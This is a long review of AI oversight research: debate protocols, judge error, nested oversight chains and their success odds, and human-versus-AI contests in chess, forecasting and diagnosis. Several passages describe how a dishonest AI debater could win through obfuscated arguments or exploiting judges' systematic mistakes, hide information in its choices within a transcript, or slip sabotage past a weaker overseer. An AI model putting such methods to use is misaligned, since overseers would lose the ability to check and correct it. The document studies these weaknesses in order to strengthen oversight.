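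Alice and Bob both know that at least one of those statements is false, but neither can tell which. Bob has to pick a range more or less at random, and he will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor, so he loses the debate even though he was right. Alice can construct this argument with little work, but refuting it could take Bob longer than anyone can wait. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it appeared in practical trials of debate. It weakens the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. To a judge, an obfuscated argument about medicine or economics would look like a sound argument in which nobody could find a fault.

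### Writing the whole argument down

One reply is the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Instead of just asserting that a range contains no factors, Alice would have to show every division, and for a large enough number she could never finish.

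In this debate, an honest debater needs only somewhat more effort than solving the problem alone would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument becomes. For example, a person could give useful feedback on an entire legal contract by reading a few disputed sentences.

People do not always agree about such sentences, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict what share of people would agree. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She estimates that three in four people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

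The protocol works only for arguments that people could check in full, given enough time. A very capable system might reach correct conclusions that no such argument supports. The system also has to predict human judgements accurately, and the conclusion must not depend on tiny errors in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the share of people who would say yes to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that the procedure ends in a yes changes by less than K percentage points. The number of human answers required grows with the square of K.

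That number does not depend on the length of the argument, but it is large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require more than eight million human answers to the disputed question. The protocol was meant to prove that a fixed number is enough, and a version designed for use could presumably work with far fewer. Still, the theorem alone does not show that oversight would take little human effort.

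### Betting on where the flaw is

Debate loses much of its appeal if everything must be written down, because the debaters can no longer skip most of the argument. The 2025 protocol is meant to keep that advantage by changing Bob's job. Alice, now called the prover, still divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and bets that it is too high or too low.

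Suppose Alice divides her false claim about the prime number into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each of her ten statements a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too low. If the statement is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, and if it is false she loses 0.9. Since she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, her average gain is

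0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Under the old rules, Alice would have won nine times out of ten. Bob can now be certain that her argument fails somewhere without knowing where. The full protocol repeats the process over several levels. Most rounds compare Bob's estimates with those he gave one level earlier, and only the last level uses human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can find estimates that she cannot profitably bet against, on average over many questions.

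The new rules are harder on an honest prover, because Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest prover therefore needs to know the answer to every smaller claim and to have a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × e of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a stability of 4, however many studies there are. A 5% chance of error in each favourable study then means at most a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. A chain of 20 steps that must all be right has a stability of 20, so a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

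A lower ρ is better because the payoff that an honest prover can count on is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that payoff is about 1 in 4,000 for the argument about the drug and 1 in 64 million if every level is a chain of 20 steps. Bob's work also increases steeply with the number of claims at each level, q, because it contains a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten.

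The protocol rejects arguments that are not stable enough, even when they are correct. This suits oversight, because an institution using the protocol would turn down some good proposals but would not be more likely to accept bad ones. Developers could also use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training had worked, without knowing any of the correct answers.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

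### Whether one system would be enough

Both replies still need two AI systems. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate may be unrealistic because it assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Two copies of one model would be equally able, but they might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted system can convince a limited judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, provided that the problem has a precise mathematical definition. The proof fails when some of the steps require asking a person, and other researchers have proved that no efficient method with one system can work for all such tasks. If a conclusion depends on a thousand human judgements and a mistake in any of them would reverse it, the judge has to check all thousand. In a debate between two systems, the judge only has to check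 the one that the opponent identifies as wrong.

Chen and colleagues show that one system is enough if the conclusion would survive a few wrong judgements. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 5% of the judgements are wrong, checking 60 at random will find an error in a false conclusion about 95% of the time. Most of the technical work goes into forcing the system to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues think that many tasks could meet the condition if developers added redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability requirement, this condition favours conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence.

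### How much of a debate the judge must read

A debate can be very long even when the judge has to decide only one point. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated how much of the debate the judge has to read. They call the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that is always enough the debate query complexity.

Imagine a calculation as a network of simple gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then looks up the gate's output and its two inputs and checks them against the rule for that type of gate. With m gates, the judge reads about

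log₂(m) + 3

bits, which is 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion. The judge cannot get away with much less. If every bit of a question n bits long can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save three bits at most.

The same method works for everything in PSPACE, and the amount of reading stays proportional to log₂(n), though it can be a multiple of the minimum. If the judge's own calculation took a trillion gates, the formula would give 43 bits. If human oversight ever became this efficient, a fixed number of reviewers could keep up with a huge increase in AI output.

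Bits are a poor measure of human effort, however. The judge can decide from 23 bits because every gate follows a simple rule that everyone knows, but nobody could tell from 23 bits whether a contract clause is fair. The proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which removes the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds with realistic debaters and how questions about human values would change it.

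### Judges who make mistakes

All these protocols need a judge who can be trusted to answer the last small question. If judges err at random, a majority vote among several will usually correct the mistake. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a debater can look for them. Konstantinos Voudouris and others have made a theoretical argument that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, a failure known as judge hacking (reported in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

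The prime-counting game shows how a false claim can win when the judge holds a mistaken belief. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Suppose the judge is one of them, and Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100 when there are really 25. Her count is one too high for every range that contains 91 and correct for all others. Bob has to repeatedly point to the half that contains the error, until only 91 is left. This is the one number the judge gets wrong, so the judge declares it prime and Alice wins, even though Bob played perfectly.

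A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a debate will work. A judge who is wrong about one number in 10,000 still makes a hundred mistakes among the numbers below a million, and Alice needs only one. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his colleagues also think it crucial to measure how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards.

Voudouris and his colleagues suggest that diverse juries might reduce the danger, though not if all the jurors share the same mistaken belief, such as that 91 is prime. Some errors may be very widespread. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges anchor on the first figure they hear and misread statistics. It adds that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate had already listed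 judges who are reliably wrong about some questions as an open problem.

A debater could also cause harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many ways to win honestly, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. In a debate about whether a drug works, for example, it could make only true statements but pick the ones that make a rival manufacturer look careless.

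Holland and colleagues analyse this in the protocol where Alice predicts human opinions. The judge has to allow her some margin of error. With K = 1 the margin is about 0.17 percentage points, so she can choose between saying 75.0% and 75.1%. One such choice conveys almost no information, but the total may grow in proportion to the number of steps, and there could be thousands. They propose a check for small deviations that persist over many steps. This would limit the trick but make the judge's job longer, and it would not stop information from getting into the transcript in other ways.

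### A chain of overseers

Another idea is for people to start with a weak AI system they trust, use it to check a somewhat stronger one, and, once that one has passed, use it to check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and gives a way to calculate how often it would succeed.

They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Both have an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the overseer's rating is G and the stronger system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

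1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

These are ratings for a particular task, and general ability affects them only within a certain range. Engels and colleagues describe the relation with a curve in three phases. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a player cannot do the task at all and its task rating stays flat: a toddler who gets a little cleverer still loses every game of chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the task rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂ it is flat again, because there is nothing left to improve. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however much cleverer one of them is. If E₁ is the lowest task rating and g the player's general ability, the rating on the sloping part is

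E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where α is the number of task points gained per point of general ability. The overseer and the system that it oversees each have their own curve. The best tasks for oversight are those where the overseer starts with an advantage and also gains more from extra ability. The last phase could help too, since a system that has reached the top of its curve becomes no harder to oversee as it gets more intelligent.

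For a chain to work, every check in it has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose the final system is D points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and T points ahead in task rating, and that one point of general ability adds one task point for both sides. With n equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((T − D + D/n)/400))^(−n).

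If both gaps are 400 points, the task favours neither side, and a single check succeeds 1/11 of the time, or 9%. With an intermediate system halfway between the two, the overseer in each check is only 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. But both checks must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, so adding the intermediate system makes oversight less likely to succeed.

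Suppose the task favours the overseer by 300 points, leaving it 100 points behind at the task. A single check then succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps, the overseer at each step is 200 points behind in general ability but 100 points ahead at the task, so it wins 64% of the time, and the chain succeeds 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time. The table also shows longer chains and a case with twice the general gap.

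| Number of steps | Gap of 400, task favours neither side | Gap of 400, task favours overseer by 300 | Gap of 800, task favours overseer by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 17% |

Chains help most when the gap in ability is large and the task favours the overseer. In the last column, using four steps more than triples the chance of success. Even so, the best chain across the larger gap succeeds less often than a single check across the smaller gap.

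Engels and colleagues also estimated the curves from four simulated games between language models. At a general gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the overseer looks for sabotage in a program, and 9.4% in Wargames, where it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

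These figures do not predict how well oversight would work today. The games are simple, and the models deceived because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned to in training. The experiments ended in April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current systems. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer, so it partly measures popularity. The researchers also did not run a whole chain of checks. They multiplied the probabilities of separate checks, which is correct only if the checks are independent. If each system learned its blind spots from the one before, the same kind of sabotage might get past them all.

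The framework is still useful for showing how reliable each check must be. If a failure is permanent and each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that people are still in control drops to one half after 69 rounds. At the failure rate estimated for Debate, it would drop that far after about one round. Engels and colleagues contrast the lack of such figures for AI with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the requirement that American nuclear reactors keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

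## Contests between human groups and AI systems

In 1999, more than 50,000 people jointly played a single game of chess against Garry Kasparov, who was widely considered the best player in the world. Although their opponent was human, the game is a good example of how a large group can organise itself against an opponent far stronger than nearly all its members. Like the later contests between people and AI systems, it is relevant only to performance, not to oversight.

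### Kasparov versus the World

In its 1999 game against Kasparov, the World Team chose its moves by plurality vote, so a move could win even if most voters had chosen other moves. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who chose moves this way in 1996, so Microsoft, which hosted the later game, recruited four strong teenage players as advisers and set a slow pace. In each 48-hour cycle, Kasparov had 12 hours to move, the advisers had 12 to write their recommendations, the voters had 18 to discuss and vote, and the organisers had 6 to check the votes.

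One of the advisers, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, became the centre of the team. She kept an analysis tree, a branching record of the moves people had suggested on the game's bulletin board and the refutations others had found. Volunteers could see which lines others had already examined, and voters could see the argument for a move. Much stronger players, including a group of grandmasters in St Petersburg, began to send her their ideas.

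On the tenth move, Krush found an idea that nobody had played in a recorded game, persuaded another adviser to back it, and won 53% of the vote. On the 18th, the other three advisers all recommended the same move, but voters chose, by 43% to 35%, one that grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found and Krush had endorsed. On the 19th, bulletin board users found a flaw in the St Petersburg grandmasters' analysis. In September, Kasparov told a press conference he had no idea how the game would end, and he later said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

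Exhaustive computer tables later confirmed that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. The team lost the draw on the 54th move, when voters followed Krush's recommendation to sacrifice a pawn. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed Krush's recommendation and a weaker move won the vote, but the game was already lost. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

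The World Team played well because Krush's tree combined the discoveries of a few dozen serious analysts and most voters then followed her, not because the errors of 50,000 independent votes cancelled out, as in Condorcet's theorem. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. This made her the "opinion leader" of the jury models, so the vote did not correct her mistakes. The team also needed two days for each move, and could hardly have built the tree in an ordinary game lasting a few hours.

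### Chess players with engines

Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. He responded by promoting advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program but makes the final decision. He and Veselin Topalov tied the first such match 3–3 in León in June 1998.

Later tournaments let anyone enter, alone or in teams, with any software. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two American amateurs skilled with chess software, won the first of a prominent series in 2005 against a field that included grandmasters. For some years, an average player with engines could occasionally outperform both the best grandmasters and the best engines working alone. This is complementarity in the strict sense, and it depended more on knowing how to use the programs than on talent at chess.

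The advantage that human-computer chess teams had over engines alone did not last. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little advantage in adding a person. Kasparov still maintained in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers. But in that year's Ultimate Challenge, an open online tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor came first and the best human-computer team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but engines have become much stronger since. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so a human partner has little room to show an advantage.

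A human partner becomes less useful as the engine improves, even if the partner's skill stays the same. Suppose the engine makes one mistake in 100 moves, and its partner overrules it five times, once to correct the mistake and four times to replace a good move. If two of those four replacements are worse than the engine's choices, the partner has made the play worse overall. When the engine made ten mistakes in 100 moves, the same habit of overruling it could easily have improved the play.

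### Ten professionals against ten bots

Forecasting is a better test of current AI than chess, because the questions resemble those that governments and companies ask, and nobody knows the answers in advance. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly sets teams of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, against teams of ten bots. Each bot is a program that searches for news, prompts one or more language models for a forecast, and submits it automatically.

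*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. They had to predict, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots to compare with them by scores on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were picked. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

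For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score on a question is then

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70% and it happened, the bots score −15. If it did not happen, they score +29, because they had put 40% on the correct outcome and the professionals only 30%. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the correct outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

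Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the series up to date:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) |

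The bots showed no clear improvement for a year, then nearly caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show which side was better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The result also doesn't prove that they were equal, since it is compatible with a real five-point lead for either side.

The professionals were still ahead individually. In spring they took nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, and in summer they took six, including the first four. The contest's rules may partly explain this lead, because professionals could read nine colleagues' forecasts before submitting their own, which gave them some of the benefit of a team.

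Adding more bots did not help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. The median gives every bot equal influence, so many weak bots can pull the team's forecast away from the strong bots' forecasts. In the spring, the best bot alone scored about −4.5 and teams of two to ten all scored around −2, so adding good bots beyond the second gained little. One likely reason is that the bots shared their mistakes. In a survey of bot makers, nine of the ten best-placed respondents had used the same model, GPT-5.4.

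AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI came third in spring 2026, and that on 20 August, with the summer round still under way, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose system came third in spring, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In July, a few top forecasters told the blogger Scott Alexander that they were no longer sure of beating the bots (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

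### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, another forecasting contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

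Half the questions in each round come from public data series, such as share prices. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May, which is not very surprising, because looking up a lot of data helps with such questions. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. These questions are more often about one-off events, and in July Cassi's system outscored the superforecasters on them for the first time.

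The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions from the latest AI systems, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each set. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In the meantime, the Metaculus tournaments are the better guide, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week.

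Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises another problem, though the company has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price for each question. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, as one would expect if it mostly copied them.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much a copier would score. ForecastBench rates forecasters on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight would earn 100. These were the scores on market questions in August:

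| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than a forecaster who always answered 50%. With it, they still did worse than they would have by copying it. Across the whole contest, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests. (The test was a little harsh, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one forecasters had seen.)

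The objection that AI systems copy market prices is strong against most AI entries but weaker against the best one, Cassi's system, which scored nearly six points more than a copier would have. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But developers have entered hundreds of AI systems, whereas the superforecasters had one attempt. Cassi's system attracted attention because it ranked first among those hundreds, so its score probably reflects luck as well as skill.

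Prediction markets are human institutions, so to the extent that AI systems rely on market prices, a contest between AI and superforecasters is partly a contest between two users of the same institution. The *Financial Times* tested AI on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market. According to Dominus, the newspaper took this to mean that the AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

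Superforecasters disagree about what parity would mean. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many think AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as those about weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He adds that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an equally accurate machine would be much cheaper and faster. He sees AI's ability to make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a main open question. Governments need such forecasts to compare policies, but they are hard to score because only one of the possible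 election results happens.

### Markets against crowds of models

Language models do much worse against a market when they cannot look anything up. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and averaged their answers. He measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. The market's closing price scored 0.098. The models' average scored 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

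The closing price had an unfair advantage, because traders could follow the news until the last moment, while the models had no information from after their training. Douven also compared each model with the market's price on the date its training data ended. The models' errors were still about twice as large on average, and all 15 models did worse than the market. Some questions had even been settled before a model's training ended, so the answer might have been in its training data.

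He then looked for better ways to combine the models' forecasts, using 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended. A simple average scored 0.313. A formula with weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241, slightly better than always answering 50%. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to receive more weight than models that were accurate on their own. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. This fits the theory of correlated errors, since even a poor forecaster is useful if its mistakes are distinctive and predictable.

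Models lost badly to a market but matched professional forecasters when used inside bots, most likely because the bots could search the news and their makers had built elaborate procedures around the models. The makers also chose the best models they could find, whereas five of Douven's fifteen models were small enough to run on a local computer.

### When AI systems deliberate

People often reach better answers by talking, which would give human institutions an advantage if AI systems could not do the same. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested whether they can in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They put three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, into a chat room and told them to exchange short messages until they agreed on an answer.

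In one experiment, the models looked at photographs of a glass jar and estimated how many small discs it held. The answer a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses, with a mean squared error of 0.164 against 0.195 on a logarithmic scale. Talking to each other also worked better than just seeing each other's estimates. The groups improved in the same way when they judged which of 100 papers a leading AI conference had accepted for oral presentation and which it had rejected.

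The improvement depended on mixing different models. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, on either the jars or the papers. Mixed groups did not always beat their best member. Google's model alone did better than the mixed groups at counting discs, as did Anthropic's at judging papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues still recommend mixed groups, because people rarely know in advance which model will be best at a new task. They tested only small models, so the most capable ones might gain less, or nothing.

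The researchers also had the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The groups' combined forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, although the models could not search for news and their training had ended before the tournament draw. Douven's models did far worse, but on a harder kind of question. The strength of national teams changes slowly, and the market's favourite won 35 of the 44 contests, so a model with year-old knowledge could get most of them right. With only 44 results, a modest difference in accuracy between the groups and the market would also be hard to detect.

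If this finding extends to stronger models, human groups cannot count on discussion to keep them ahead. An AI developer can assemble a mixed panel in seconds and run it on thousands of questions at once. The remaining advantages of human groups in these contests are mostly their knowledge, such as facts nobody has written down, and the differences in how their members think.

### Diagnosis: one doctor at a time

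The largest recent gap between people and AI comes from medicine. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI described a study it published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

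However, Microsoft tested individual physicians rather than hospitals. A generalist with one of the hard cases would normally call in specialists, ask colleagues for a second opinion and perhaps transfer the patient. Microsoft also did not test physicians working with AI models, which other researchers have studied.

A group of physicians could in principle close the gap by voting, even though each is usually wrong. The 40% judges in Condorcet's model get worse as a group because there are only two answers, so everyone who is wrong agrees. A diagnosis has many possible wrong answers. Suppose eight physicians are each right 36% of the time, independently, and no two of them ever make the same wrong diagnosis. The correct diagnosis then wins the most votes whenever at least two of them find it, with probability

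1 − 0.64⁸ − 8 × 0.36 × 0.64⁷ ≈ 0.85.

That would slightly exceed the system's 83%. Real physicians would do worse, because a case that misleads one doctor tends to mislead others, often towards the same wrong diagnosis. But specialists would start from more than 36% on cases in their own field, and could discuss them as well as vote.

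## Experiments that combine human and AI judgement

A hospital that buys a system like MAI-DxO has to decide whether to show physicians the system's diagnosis and leave the final decision to them, or to collect the physicians' diagnoses first and then combine them with the system's. The order matters because people who have seen an AI's answer tend to repeat its mistakes.

### A hundred experiments with AI advice

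*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. To compare very different tasks, the paper converts the 370 results into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely scores spread).

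Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means the average combination would beat only about 41% of the better partner's solo scores.

Combinations of people and AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds in photographs 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which would mean that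 people add least where the AI is most capable.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 results concerned creation, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the loss on decisions was statistically significant. One explanation is that the person and the AI can divide creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, both made the whole decision. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given its answer, made no significant difference on average.

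In the newer generative AI results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI fell slightly further behind the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). However, results varied widely between experiments, and people can still contribute when the AI is stronger. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

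### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants which answers were right.

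Only 10 of the 74 publications included any feedback of this kind. Berger and colleagues compared their results with the rest:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | g = −0.17 | g = 0.12 |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | g = −0.31 | g = 0.30 |

The second row suggests why explanations had seemed useless. A plausible explanation may mislead people who never learn whether the AI was right, but help those who can compare it with the outcome.

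Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the average of those results could be zero or slightly negative. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even if feedback works, overseers often can't get it in time, as with the fifty-year pension reform. An institution could still train its reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, as long as the AI fails in similar ways on new ones.

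### Deference to wrong answers

Two recent sets of experiments gave people deliberately unreliable advice. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes it, a confident-sounding wrong one.

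According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first experiment who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. They could hardly tell correct advice from incorrect, even though anyone can check the answer to the bat puzzle by adding two numbers. Participants answered correctly about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when it gave correct answers and 31% when it gave incorrect ones. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it was wrong.

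These figures give a rough idea of how good such a chatbot must be to help. If it is right with probability p, people who can consult it are right with probability

0.71p + 0.31(1 − p) = 0.31 + 0.40p.

By this estimate, people using the chatbot would be more accurate than either people alone, who were right 46% of the time, or the chatbot alone only if p, the chatbot's accuracy, were in the narrow range between about 38% and 52%. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would do much better without the people. The estimate assumes that people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated this one, but Berger and colleagues would expect them to adjust if they saw the results.

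Valerio Capraro and two colleagues asked people questions that AI usually gets wrong, about visual details in films, so that relying on AI would not be sensible. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. The share of answers in which people admitted they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. When people with AI were paid for accuracy, their accuracy rose only to 16% and the share of such admissions only to 8%. These participants had little reason to study the AI's weaknesses, and a professional reviewer might do better. Still, the experiments suggest that a person's approval of an AI's answer is weak evidence that the person checked it.

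### Pooling independent diagnoses

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) simulated groups by combining lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and language models. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The physicians had already submitted 40,762 lists, each with the most likely diagnosis first. The researchers asked each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses in the same cases. Group members did not see one another's answers, so they could not defer to them.

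Free-text diagnoses are hard to count as votes because two physicians may use different names for the same disease, so a program matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms. A diagnosis received one point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model and added them up.

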